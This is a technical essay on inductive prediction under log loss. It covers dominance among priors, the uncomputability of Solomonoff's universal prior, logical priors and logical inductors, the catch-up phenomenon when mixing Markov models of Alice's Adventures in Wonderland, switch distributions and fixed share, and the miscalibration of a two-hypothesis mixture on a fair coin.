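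It follows that no computable prior dominates all the others. It also follows that for every computable prior P there is a computable prior that strictly dominates it. Let D be the prior that is certain of the sequence built against P, and let

R(x) = ½·P(x) + ½·D(x).

R's regret against P is at most 1 bit on any data, but P's regret against R is at least n − 1 bits on the first n bits of the sequence built against P. The same construction works on R. For example, if P is Laplace's rule, R assigns probability 3/4 to an initial 0, so the sequence built against R starts with 1 and continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Adding that sequence to the mixture gives a third prior that strictly dominates both P and R.

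### How the universal prior escapes

A similar argument applies to computable functions. Suppose a program f could calculate every computable function, with f(i, x) as the value of function i at x. Then g(x) = f(x, x) + 1 would be computable but would differ from each function i at input i, so no such f exists. The argument fails if f also covers programs that sometimes run forever. When program x never finishes on input x, neither f(x, x) nor g(x) has a value. A single program can simulate all programs, including itself, as long as some are allowed not to finish.

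Levin's semimeasures apply this idea to probabilities. They allow machines to stop printing, so the universal prior can belong to the class it dominates. There is still a sequence whose every bit is the one with the lower probability under the universal prior, but no program can print it. A program can't determine which probability is lower, because its estimates of both keep rising by unknown amounts. Every computable forecaster also does badly on this sequence. The universal prior's log loss on the first n symbols is at least n bits, so the loss of any forecaster it dominates is at least n bits minus a constant.

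However, only the probabilities of whole sequences are lower semicomputable. A forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and as the estimates of both rise, the ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg proves that the forecasts are not lower semicomputable. If a program could approximate them from below, we could use it to build a sequence by writing 1s until the program confirms that another 1 has a probability above 1/2, then writing a 0, and repeating these two steps forever. The confirmation must come each time, because the universal prior learns every computable sequence, including those that end in an endless run of 1s. The resulting sequence is computable, but the universal prior gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the fact that it learns every computable sequence.

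The forecasts are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, but it can never determine how far off the current guess is, or in which direction. Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline has to stop the calculation early. As Sterkenburg points out, if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make that decision, a computer can't carry out the method.

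### Dominance at different levels of computability

Hutter worked out which kinds of prior can dominate which classes. The table gives the main results.

| Kind of prior | Can it dominate all computable priors? | Can it dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures? | Can it dominate all limit-computable priors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable, exactly or to any chosen precision | No | No | No |
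| Lower semicomputable semimeasure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit-computable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any, with no computability requirement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row needs semimeasures because a lower semicomputable probability distribution is always computable. The probabilities of all sequences of a given length sum to 1, so lower bounds on all but one give an upper bound on the remaining one.

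Solomonoff also proposed a normalised version of the universal prior, which scales up the forecasts for 0 and 1 at each step so that they sum to 1. It gives every sequence at least as much probability as the original does, so it dominates the original with c = 1. This is possible only because the original leaves some probability unassigned. The argument from dominance is sound here, since the normalised version never has a higher log loss on any data. Its sequence probabilities are limit-computable rather than lower semicomputable, but this makes little difference to a forecaster, because the original's forecasts are also only limit-computable.

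Putnam's argument also explains the "no" in the third row. Hutter shows that the limit-computable functions are exactly those that a computer can calculate to any chosen precision if it has a halting oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever halt. Given a limit-computable prior, such a computer can therefore build a sequence that this prior predicts badly, and a prior that is certain of the sequence is itself limit-computable. Stronger oracles, which decide whether programs with access to weaker oracles halt, define further levels of computability. Sterkenburg notes that the two diagonal arguments rule out a universally optimal predictor at each of these levels.

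Of the classes Hutter compares, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest that a limit-computable prior can dominate, though he notes that no largest such class exists. Jürgen Schmidhuber found a larger natural class, the cumulatively enumerable semimeasures, which also has a member that dominates the whole class.

### A prior over logical theories

The priors built by adding one sequence at a time are artificial. Abram Demski found a more natural example in 2015, in the forum post *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*. The hypotheses of this prior are programs that list sentences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, with an extra predicate B, where B(n) is true if the nth bit of the data is 1. Shorter programs have larger weights, and the prior excludes hypotheses that contradict the axioms.

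The proof of dominance uses a program that simulates a universal machine on random input and lists B(n) or not-B(n) depending on the nth bit the machine prints. These sentences never contradict the axioms, because the axioms don't mention B. The program has a fixed length, so the logical prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior gives it.

To prove that the dominance is strict, Demski uses a hypothesis under which the data are a list of arithmetical truths. Each sentence s of arithmetic that doesn't contain B is given a number, and the hypothesis includes the statement that B holds of that number if and only if s is true. A short program can list all these statements, so the hypothesis has positive weight. Under it, the data must encode a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which is a set of sentences that includes the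 axioms, answers every arithmetical question, and never contradicts itself.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program prints such an extension. But a machine with random input can print uncomputable sequences by copying its coin tosses, so Demski relies on Antonín Kučera's theorem that random input produces a complete consistent extension with probability zero. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) calls a class of sequences with this property negligible, and gives the complete extensions of Peano arithmetic as the first known example.

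*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a closely related fact, which has an elementary proof. Suppose we number all programs and list a "yes" or "no" answer to whether each one halts and prints 1. We call the list correct if it has "yes" for every program that halts and prints 1, and "no" for every program that halts and prints 0. The remaining answers can be either. Every complete consistent extension contains a correct list, because the axioms can verify any computation that finishes. But no program can produce a correct list, because another program could use it to look up the answer about itself, then print 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no".

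Suppose a universal machine with random input prints a correct list with probability r above zero. Then the following program could produce a correct list.

1. Choose a length k at which the k-bit beginnings of correct lists have a total probability of at most 1.2r, and store those beginnings in the program.
2. To answer question n, simulate the machine on more and more inputs. Keep the outputs that start with a stored beginning and are long enough to include answer n.
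3. When the outputs kept so far have a total probability of 0.8r, give the answer that the majority of this probability supports.

If the majority were wrong, incorrect lists would take up at least 0.4r of the 1.2r of probability available. That would leave at most 0.8r for the correct lists, but those have probability r. So the majority is always right, and the program answers every question correctly. Since no program can do this, r must be zero.

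### Two definitions of dominance

In the post, Demski required the dominance inequality to hold for every event, meaning every measurable set of infinite sequences, not just for the event that the data begin with a particular finite sequence. The proof of strictness seemed to need this because both priors give each individual complete extension a probability of zero and differ only on the set of all of them. Demski compared this to mixing a distribution over the rational numbers with a uniform distribution over an interval. The mixture gives the set of irrational numbers a positive probability, although each irrational number still has probability zero.

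A commenter proved that the two definitions agree for probability distributions. Suppose α·P(x) ≥ Q(x) for every finite sequence x.

- Any event that depends on a limited number of bits is a union of finitely many non-overlapping events of the form "the data begin with x". Adding up the inequalities for those sequences gives the inequality for the event.
- If the inequality holds for each of a growing series of events, it holds for their union, because the probabilities converge to the probability of the union. The same goes for a shrinking series and its intersection.
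- By a standard result, the monotone class theorem, these two steps cover every event.

The converse is immediate, since "the data begin with x" is itself an event.

The proof does not cover semimeasures such as the universal prior. The probability this prior assigns to a set of infinite sequences depends on how one treats outputs that stop, which Demski's post doesn't specify. The commenter expected the dominance theorem to hold for many reasonable ways of treating them.

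The strictness result does not depend on that choice, because it can be proved with finite sequences alone. Suppose the logical prior assigns probability one in a thousand to the hypothesis that the data encode arithmetical truths. Then, for every k, it assigns at least that much in total to the k-bit beginnings of complete extensions. The universal prior's total for the same beginnings tends to zero as k grows, because the machine has zero probability of printing a whole extension, and the probability that it stops only after k bits tends to zero. Once this total falls below one in a billion, at least one of the beginnings must be more than a million times as probable under the logical prior as under the universal prior. The universal prior's regret on that beginning is about 20 bits, and with larger k it can exceed any limit.

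The extra coverage would matter to a learner whose data included an oracle's answers. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai imagines an alien who claims to have a device that decides the truth of any statement in some logic. A prior defined within that logic gives the claim zero probability, though a person would give it a small positive one. A commenter points out that a learner with the universal prior can still use such a device. If a box reliably identifies programs that never halt, a computable rule can use its answers to predict that those programs will keep running, and the universal prior gives that rule positive weight. But the universal prior lacks the logical prior's ability to predict the answers themselves.

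### Logical inductors

A logical inductor gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day while a slower process proves theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as market prices, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition, and prove that the prices converge to a coherent probability distribution over complete theories, written P∞. (They also prove a form of calibration.)

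To predict sequences, they add symbols b₁, b₂ and so on, which the axioms do not mention, to stand for the bits of the data. They prove that P∞ dominates the universal prior M:

P∞(x) ≥ C·M(x) for some constant C above 0 and every finite sequence x.

The proof in *Logical Induction* constructs traders who would profit if P∞ did not dominate M. One trader has $1 to spend and buys shares in "the data begin with x" whenever the price is below one twentieth of M(x). The trader checks this using approximations that never exceed M(x), so it never buys a share that fails the test. Each cent therefore buys shares with an expected payout of more than 20 cents under M. Without dominance, the price for some x stays low enough for the trader to keep buying until the expected payout reaches $10. The shares must then pay at least $10 on at least one possible sequence, for a profit of at least $9. Replacing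 20 with ever larger numbers gives a series of traders, and a combination of them can make unlimited profits at limited risk. No such strategy can exist against a logical inductor.

The dominance is strict. If a program can list a set of statements that are jointly consistent with the axioms, P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them being true together. One program can list, for every program that halts and prints 0 or 1, the statement that the data match that program's output. P∞ therefore gives a positive probability to the data matching all of these outputs, while the universal prior gives this a probability of zero.

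This difference matters for reasoning about logic. Someone might try to learn arithmetic by conditioning the universal prior on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the prior probability of all the axioms so far would tend to zero, so the conditional probabilities might not be well-behaved. Under P∞, the probability of all the axioms so far stays above a fixed positive number.

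However, the theorem concerns only the limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same work, describes logical inductors as computable approximations to a distribution that dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. A learner that takes its forecasts from these approximations on a computable schedule is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence on which it fails. The theorem also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero. They call their algorithm impractical, with poor bounds on how fast it converges.

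No other construction could make the limit easier to compute. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) consider all priors over arithmetic that give every theorem a probability of 1 and assign the sum of the probabilities to any disjunction of statements that the axioms prove incompatible. Some of these priors, which include P∞, are limit-computable, but none can be approximated from below or from above. Given such a prior, one could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, choosing each sentence or its negation so that the choices always have positive joint probability. This would produce a complete consistent extension of the axioms, so the prior must be at least as hard to compute as some such extension.

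Mercier and colleagues don't think limit-computability is good enough. They write that "a miss here is as good as a mile", because a limit-computable prior comes with no guarantee about how fast its approximations converge. Statisticians also rely on results about infinite samples, but they usually know something about how fast their methods converge.

A further natural requirement puts the prior beyond every level of this hierarchy. The requirement is that the probability that all numbers have some property equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. Mercier and colleagues prove that a prior meeting this requirement gives every true statement of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every false one a probability of 0. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic can define such a prior.

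### The lack of a best prior

The step from P to R works even if P is not computable. Every prior loses at least one bit a round on some sequence, which may or may not be computable, and an equal mixture of the prior and that sequence strictly dominates the prior. Repeating the step gives an endless series of priors. A mixture of the whole series dominates all of them, but this mixture also loses at least one bit a round on some sequence.

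Dai reaches a similar conclusion from Berry's paradox. For any prior, "the first object whose probability falls below some extremely small number" is a short description, so Dai argues that an ideal prior should give that object more probability than the original prior does. A commenter replies that every formalisable prior has this problem, and that a learner may as well treat such objects as random. This is sensible, but it means accepting a prior that others strictly dominate.

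Strict dominance is still a better reason than mutual dominance, because two priors can't each strictly dominate the other. But it does not guarantee better forecasts over a given period. Suppose a mixture puts weight 1/2 on the sequence that defeats the universal prior, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ on the universal prior, and the rest on a fair coin. This mixture strictly dominates the universal prior, but after 900 consecutive 1s it gives another 1 a probability of about 1/2, while a universal prior based on an ordinary machine would give it a probability close to 1.

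How much a learner could reduce its loss by switching from the universal prior also depends on where the data come from. If they come from a computable process, the average reduction can't exceed the universal prior's bounded regret against that process, because no prior has a lower expected loss than the process's true probabilities. The logical prior and P∞ can reduce the loss by more than this only on data from uncomputable sources. For someone who thinks nature is computable, strict dominance is a weak reason to switch to either of them.

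One could instead keep the universal prior as the best compromise between wide coverage and computability. Sterkenburg replies that it could equally be said to fail on both, because its forecasts are not computable and its hypotheses go beyond the computable processes it was meant to cover. If computability doesn't matter, a mixture of all computable distributions also learns every computable process, and its forecast probabilities always sum to 1.

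If computability does matter, another computable prior always strictly dominates the current one, but using it means running one more hypothesis. Whether that hypothesis is worth adding depends on how likely the new pattern is and how much computing time the learner can spare. Sterkenburg thinks that the advice to approximate universal prediction amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that the designer of a learning algorithm would do better to think hard about which assumptions it should make.

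## A slowly learning mixture that predicts a novel letter by letter

The third step of the argument from dominance is that a constant amount of extra loss matters little over a long run of data. We can check this numerically by predicting the text of a novel. A mixture of two language models can keep its total loss within one bit of the better model's throughout the book and still have thousands of bits of loss that someone with the same two models could have avoided.

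### Two models of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*

In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2011), van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij predict Lewis Carroll's book one character at a time. The text has 166,926 characters, including spaces and punctuation, and uses 84 different symbols. The simple model, a first-order Markov chain, predicts each character from the one before it. The complex model, a second-order Markov chain, uses the two before it. The simple model has 84 × 83 = 6,972 probabilities to learn, and the complex model has 84² × 83 = 585,648, which is more than three for every character in the book.

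Both models start with uniform weights over all possible values of these probabilities, so they learn by a version of Laplace's rule. If a context has occurred m times and a symbol followed it j times, the model gives that symbol a probability of (j+1)/(m+84) the next time. In a new context every symbol gets 1/84, for a loss of 6.4 bits. Suppose "q" has occurred 100 times, always followed by "u". The simple model then gives "u" a probability of 101/184, or 55 per cent. The complex model keeps separate counts for "q" after "e", "q" after a space, and so on. If 25 of the 100 came after an "e", then after "eq" it gives "u" a probability of 26/109, or 24 per cent.

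Over the first 26,000 characters, the simple model gains a lead of about 7,200 bits. After that the complex model predicts better, and it catches up at around 58,000 characters. A mixture that starts with a weight of 1/2 on each model follows the simple one until about that point. Between 26,000 and 58,000 characters, its loss is therefore about 0.22 bits per character higher than the complex model's. In an earlier version of the paper, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) found a longer delay with Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. The simple model led by about 40,000 bits after 100,000 characters, and the complex one caught up only at about 310,000.

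After every character, the mixture's total loss is guaranteed to be at most one bit above the lower of the two models' totals. But Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, point out that the mixture's loss can never be below that lower total, because an average of two probabilities is never greater than the larger of them. A forecaster who used the simple model for the first 26,000 characters and the complex model afterwards would do better than either model alone. At 58,000 characters, this forecaster's total loss would be about 7,200 bits below the mixture's, and it would stay that far below for the rest of the book.

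### Why the weights change so late

The two models start with equal weights, so by Bayes' rule, after n characters

weight of complex model / weight of simple model = 2^(total loss of simple model − total loss of complex model).

At 26,000 characters this ratio is about 2⁻⁷²⁰⁰. The complex model then has to make up all 7,200 bits before the weights are equal again, even if it already predicts better. Its weight is about 0.1 per cent when it is 10 bits behind and about 99.9 per cent when it is 10 bits ahead. At a gain of 0.22 bits per character, it takes about 90 characters to go from 10 bits behind to 10 bits ahead. The weights depend on the difference in total loss so far, while which model is better for the next character depends on how that difference is changing.

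Van Erven and colleagues call this delay the catch-up phenomenon. It also occurs when the complex model contains the true source. Suppose the data are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 1. The simple model fixes the mean at 0, and the complex model estimates it from the data. The simple model's squared error is always 0.01 and the complex model's is about 1/n after n observations, so the complex model is better after the first hundred. By a rough calculation in the paper, the mixture follows the simple model until (ln n)/n falls below 0.01, at about 650 observations. The mixture loses only about three bits through this long delay, because the two models' forecasts are so similar.

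In some problems the best model keeps changing, and the mixture's extra loss has no fixed limit. When a forecaster uses a histogram to estimate a smooth probability density, the number of bins that works well grows with the cube root of n, the number of observations. The mixture can be late to adapt each time that number increases. Van Erven and colleagues show in the 2008 version that the lowest achievable worst-case total extra loss grows like n^(1/3). An earlier theorem suggests that the mixture's total grows faster, like n^(1/3)·(log n)^(2/3), and their experiments agree, though they have no proof for the mixture itself. Larger neural networks are similar in that they often need more training data before they overtake smaller ones. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) gives this as the reason for not using an ordinary Bayesian mixture to combine neural-network classifiers.

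### A prior over switching sequences

The remedy is to include the changes of model among the hypotheses. A switching sequence specifies which model to use first, when to change, and which model to use after each change. The switch distribution of van Erven and colleagues is a mixture of all such sequences. With N models, the weight of a sequence is the product of

- 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of segments, so that a sequence with no changes has m = 1;
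- 1/N for the choice of model in each segment;
- s/(t(t−1)) for each change, where t is the round of the change and s is the round in which the previous segment began.

A change from the simple to the complex model at character 26,001 therefore has a weight of 2⁻² × (1/2)² × 1/(26,001 × 26,000), or about 2⁻³³. The switch distribution's regret against a forecaster who knew exactly when to change is at most about 33 bits, so it saves nearly all of the 7,200 bits. In the experiment, it starts to predict like the complex model almost as soon as that model becomes better.

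The sequences without changes have a total weight of 1/2 and together make up the ordinary mixture. The switch distribution therefore gives every text at least half the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it, so its regret against that mixture is at most one bit. The reverse does not hold. Suppose one expert always gives the symbol 1 probability 0.9, another always gives it 0.1, and the data are a hundred 1s followed by a hundred 0s. The ordinary mixture loses 347 bits, while the switch distribution loses at most 48. The difference grows without limit as the runs get longer, so the switch distribution strictly dominates the ordinary mixture.

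The argument from dominance is useful here. The learner risks one bit and could save thousands, and we have good reason to expect data on which it does, because models with many parameters often start badly and improve later.

The number of switching sequences is enormous, but the learner only has to keep two weights for each model.

1. Start with a "final" weight and a "provisional" weight of 1/(2N) for every model.
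2. Average the models' forecasts, weighting each model by the sum of its two weights, rescaled so that the sums add up to 1.
3. Multiply both of a model's weights by the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred.
4. Before round t, move a share 1/t of every provisional weight into a pool, and divide the pool equally among all 2N weights.

The running time is proportional to the number of models times the length of the data. The final weights never go into the pool, so if one model keeps predicting best, the learner can settle on it permanently.

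The switch distribution limits the total loss, but it does not ensure that the learner changes models at the best moment. Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that, for some regression problems, no method can both settle on the true model and achieve the lowest possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor, at every sample size. In the example with the normal distribution, a learner would have to change models close to the hundredth observation. The switch distribution spreads its weight over all possible times, and van Erven and colleagues conclude that too little of that weight falls near the right time.

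### Fixed share

An older rule, called fixed share, uses one weight per expert. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced it for data on which different experts are best at different times. Under log loss, it works as follows.

1. Choose a switching rate α between 0 and 1, and give each of the N experts a weight of 1/N.
2. Forecast with the weighted average, then update the weights by Bayes' rule.
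3. Take a share α of each expert's weight and divide it equally among the other experts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in every round.

Step 3 keeps an expert with a bad record from falling thousands of bits behind. With two experts and α = 1/1000, its weight at the start of a round is always at least about one in a thousand, so it has to make up at most 10 bits.

Fixed share is also a mixture of sequences of experts, so the usual regret bound for mixtures applies. For a sequence with k changes in n rounds, the bound is

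log₂ N + k·log₂(N−1) + k·log₂(1/α) + (n−1−k)·log₂(1/(1−α)) bits.

The last term increases with every round in which the best expert does not change. The table gives the bounds for two models when the best expert changes once, at character 26,001, first for the length of *Alice* and then for a text ten times as long.

| Method | Regret bound for 166,926 characters (bits) | Regret bound for 1,669,260 characters (bits) |
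|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, α = 0.1 | 25,377 | 253,737 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.01 | 2,428 | 24,211 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.001 | 252 | 2,420 |
| Fixed share, α = 0.00001 | 20 | 42 |
| Switch distribution | 33 | 33 |

With α = 0.1 the bound is more than three times the 7,200 bits at stake, so it doesn't guarantee any benefit from switching. The table shows both of the drawbacks that Koolen and de Rooij list for the rule. The user has to choose the rate in advance, and the bound grows with the length of the data even if the number of changes does not. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* gives a method that tunes the rate automatically. The extra loss is the same as for estimating the bias of a coin, which with Laplace's rule is at most about 17 bits over the length of *Alice*. The method needs memory proportional to the number of experts times the number of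 rounds.

Fixed share does not dominate the ordinary mixture, because it can lose a little in every round that needs no change. Neither fixed share nor the switch distribution dominates the other. If the best expert changes every 20 rounds, fixed share with α = 1/20 has a bound of about 6 bits per change. The switch distribution's bound per change grows with the logarithm of the round number and is about 22 bits at round one million. The choice between them depends on how often the learner expects the best expert to change.

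### Objections from Bayesian statisticians

Someone whose beliefs matched the ordinary mixture would be almost certain that the catch-up phenomenon will not occur. Let P be the ordinary mixture and Q the switch distribution. If Q's total loss on a text x is at least k bits lower than P's, then P(x) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ·Q(x). Q's probabilities for all texts of a given length sum to 1, so P assigns a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ to the texts of that length on which Q saves at least k bits. In the experiment with *Dorian Gray*, Q saved about 40,000 bits, and P assigns a saving that large a probability of at most about 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰.

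Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that this is "garbage in, garbage out". They said that if the data are so improbable under the prior, the statistician should find better models and a better prior, and then use the ordinary mixture. In the 2008 version, van Erven and colleagues agree that one should use better models when one has them, but reply that correct priors may be impossible to obtain and that people have to work with wrong models all the time. A hurried practitioner can still treat the models as forecasters and combine them as well as possible. Koolen and de Rooij likewise use their own priors over sequences of experts without treating them as beliefs or assuming anything about how the data arise.

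A better model was available. In *Discussion on the paper*, Murray attributes the complex model's slow start to its uniform weights, which prevent it from applying what it has learned in one context to another. It therefore predicts poorly whenever the last two characters have rarely occurred together. Murray notes that this would happen even with text that really came from a second-order Markov chain with the statistics of English. Practical language models avoid the problem by smoothing, which means combining the counts for long contexts with those for shorter ones. Murray ran a smoothed version of the complex model on *Alice*. From the first few characters on, it predicted better than both original models, and the catch-up phenomenon disappeared. By the end of the stretch van Erven and colleagues had plotted, roughly the first half of the book, the smoothed model's total loss was about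 50,000 bits below the switch distribution's.

That is about seven times what switching had saved. The penalty for adding the smoothed model to the mixture as a third hypothesis would have been less than two bits, so dominance would have supported the addition, but it could not have led anyone to the idea of smoothing. For that, Murray had to work out why the complex model learned slowly. Murray accepts that the phenomenon may be hard to avoid in fields where people know less about the data than they do about English text, and hopes that the switch distribution will be useful there.

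### A long run of ones

The catch-up phenomenon concerns a constant that turns out to be large. A small constant can also leave a learner without a useful guarantee about its next forecast. An example is the universal prior's probability for a 0 after n 1s, which is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. Hutter gives the upper bound

K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2·log₂ log₂ n, up to a constant.

For most numbers K(n) is at least close to log₂ n, but some large numbers have a much shorter description. To specify 2²⁰, a program needs only the number 20 and an instruction to raise 2 to it. The table uses the upper bound for the numbers without an obvious pattern and applies it to the exponent for the others. It leaves out all constants, so only the comparison between rows matters.

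| 1s seen so far (n) | What a program has to specify | Rough value of K(n) (bits) | Rough probability of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 873 | 873 | 16 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1,024 = 2¹⁰ | 10 | 7 | 1 in 110 |
| 740,219 | 740,219 | 28 | 1 in 280 million |
| 1,048,576 = 2²⁰ | 20 | 9 | 1 in 370 |
| 2^1,048,576 | 20 | 9 | 1 in 370 |

The last number has 315,653 digits, yet the learner's uncertainty about the next symbol is about the same there as it was after 2²⁰ ones.

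The total loss is still small. If it never exceeds 20 bits, then a 0 can have a probability above 1 per cent in at most about 1,400 rounds, because each such round adds at least 0.0145 bits to the loss. The probability must therefore eventually stay below 1 per cent. But no program can take an arbitrary threshold and return a round after which the probability of a 0 stays below it. If such a program existed, we could use it to calculate, for any k, a number B(k) such that every n above B(k) has K(n) > k. The program and k would then describe B(k)+1 in roughly log₂ k bits plus a smaller term and a constant. For large k this is less than k bits, which contradicts K(B(k)+1) > k.

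Laplace's rule is the reverse case. Its total loss grows without limit, but we can calculate that its probability for a 0 falls below one in a thousand at n = 999 and stays below that.

Hutter thinks the extra caution at round numbers is not completely absurd. People expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, for example, and some natural processes follow powers of two. A learner who doesn't know exactly when the sequence began would also average over several possible values of n, which smooths out the peaks.

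Other priors can be designed to delay an error until a chosen date. Suppose a learner gives a weight of 99 per cent to the hypothesis that the sun will rise every day until day X and then stop, and 1 per cent to the universal prior. The first hypothesis predicts every sunrise before day X with certainty, so no number of those sunrises shifts weight from it to the universal prior. On the eve of day X, the learner is still at least 99 per cent sure that the sun won't rise the next day.

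A defender of the third step can correctly answer that such errors are limited in number as long as the learner gives the universal prior some weight. If the sun rises on day X, the hypothesis drops out and the learner has lost only about 7 bits. To make the same error on ten separate dates, each time with 99 per cent of the remaining weight on the wrong hypothesis, the learner would have to start with a weight of 10⁻²⁰ on the universal prior. Even then, its regret against the universal prior would be at most 66 bits. However, this limit is the same whether the ten dates fall next week or a million years from now, and log loss doesn't measure how much depends on the forecasts for those days.

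### When a bound of K bits guarantees nothing

A bound of K bits is useful only if the competitor predicts well enough to make up for those K bits. If the competitor's loss is g bits per round lower than that of forecasts the learner could make anyway, the bound guarantees an improvement only after K/g rounds. For *Alice*, K is 7,200 bits and g is 0.22 bits per character, which gives the delay of about 32,000 characters.

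On binary data g is at most 1, because the learner could assign probability 1/2 to every symbol, and it is often much smaller. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, someone who knows this saves only 0.029 bits per toss compared with someone who assumes a fair coin. A guarantee that the learner stays within 100 bits of the true source therefore does not ensure any improvement over the fair-coin forecasts for about the first 3,400 tosses.

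In the extreme case, K is about as large as the number of predictions. For any sequence of 1,000 bits, some hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty, and the universal prior dominates that hypothesis. But there are fewer than 2⁹⁹³ programs shorter than 993 bits, so more than 99 per cent of these sequences have no program that short. For such a sequence, the guarantee relative to that hypothesis allows a loss of at least 993 bits, while assigning probability 1/2 to every bit loses only 1,000.

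Small overheads also matter when there is little to gain. In simulations with data from a cubic curve plus noise, van Erven and colleagues found that the total extra loss was only about 20 bits. One version of the switch distribution had many more forecasters, so it gave each possible change a smaller weight, and it was slower to adopt the better model than the versions with fewer. A learner who knows the competitors can calculate this overhead in advance and decide how many to include. With the universal prior, K depends on the unknown source, so the learner generally cannot tell how many observations it needs before the guarantee is informative.

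## Loss of calibration with two biased coins and a fair one

A learner can have a small regret bound and still give wrong probabilities forever. Suppose it mixes two hypotheses about a coin with equal weight, one that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time and one that it lands tails 75 per cent of the time. The mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of either hypothesis by more than one bit. But if the coin is fair, outcomes that the mixture forecasts with about 75 per cent probability keep happening only about half the time.

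### Two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin

The learner starts with a weight of 1/2 on each of two hypotheses, a "heads coin" that lands heads with probability 3/4 and a "tails coin" that lands heads with probability 1/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads coin by (3/4)/(1/4) = 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds are 3^d to 1 after d more heads than tails. The forecast probability of heads is 1/4 plus half the weight of the heads coin. A lead of two heads therefore gives a weight of 90 per cent and a forecast of 0.70, and larger leads bring the forecast close to 0.75.

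If the coin is fair, each toss raises or lowers the logarithm of these odds by log 3 with equal probability, so the logarithm follows a random walk. Anyone can check a run that uses the decimal digits of π as the tosses, with odd digits as heads and even digits as tails.

| Tosses | Heads minus tails | Weight of the heads coin | Forecast for heads | Mixture's total loss (bits) | Total loss of the better hypothesis (bits) | Total loss of a fair-coin forecast (bits) |
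|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 98.8% | 0.744 | 9.89 | 8.91 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 99.998% | 0.750 | 53.45 | 52.45 | 50 |
| 78 | 0 | 50% | 0.500 | 94.19 | 94.19 | 78 |
| 89 | −5 | 0.4% | 0.252 | 104.50 | 103.51 | 89 |
| 100 | −2 | 10% | 0.300 | 120.01 | 119.17 | 100 |
| 200 | −12 | 0.0002% | 0.250 | 232.99 | 231.99 | 200 |

The mixture's regret against the better hypothesis stays under one bit throughout, as the bound implies. After a hundred tosses, though, the mixture has lost 20 bits more than a forecaster who always gives heads probability 1/2. A learner who is nearly certain of the heads coin loses 0.415 bits on each head and 2 bits on each tail, which averages 1.21 bits a toss on a fair coin. The forecaster who always says 1/2 loses 1 bit a toss, so the gap grows by about 0.2 bits a toss without limit.

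The learner gave heads a probability of at least 70 per cent on 69 of the first hundred tosses, and 32 of those landed heads. It gave heads at most 30 per cent on 16 tosses, and 8 of those landed heads. The timing of the forecasts, rather than bad luck, explains the poor record. The learner gives heads 70 per cent or more only when heads lead tails by at least two. Each stretch of such forecasts begins when the lead reaches two and ends when it drops to one, so it contains exactly one more tail than heads. The high forecasts therefore come true less than half the time on any sequence in which the lead keeps returning to one, whether or not a fair coin produced it.

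With probability 1, a random walk of this kind visits every value infinitely often. The learner will therefore eventually give odds of more than a million to one on the heads coin, later give the same odds on the tails coin, and keep alternating forever. These swings become rarer as the number of tosses grows, and the learner spends more time nearly certain. The probability that it is at least 99 per cent sure of one of the coins is 62 per cent after a hundred tosses, 87 per cent after a thousand and 99.6 per cent after a million.

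Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave the first general account of this behaviour. When none of the hypotheses is true, the weight still concentrates, under certain conditions, on a limited set of them, but Berk's example shows that it may never settle within that set. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, consider two hypotheses that fit the data equally badly. With a large amount of data, one of them has a weight near 1, rather than each having a weight of 1/2, and each is equally likely to be that one.

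Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause the same trouble for a long time. Suppose the coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, which makes the heads coin slightly the better hypothesis. After a thousand tosses, the learner still has a 21 per cent chance of being more than 99 per cent sure of the tails coin, and after ten thousand tosses it has a 2 per cent chance. Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees have run into confident, contradictory answers of this kind. The coin learner eventually settles on the heads coin for good, but it is still miscalibrated, because it then gives heads a 75 per cent chance on each toss and heads comes up 51 per cent of the time.

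### Repairing the mixture

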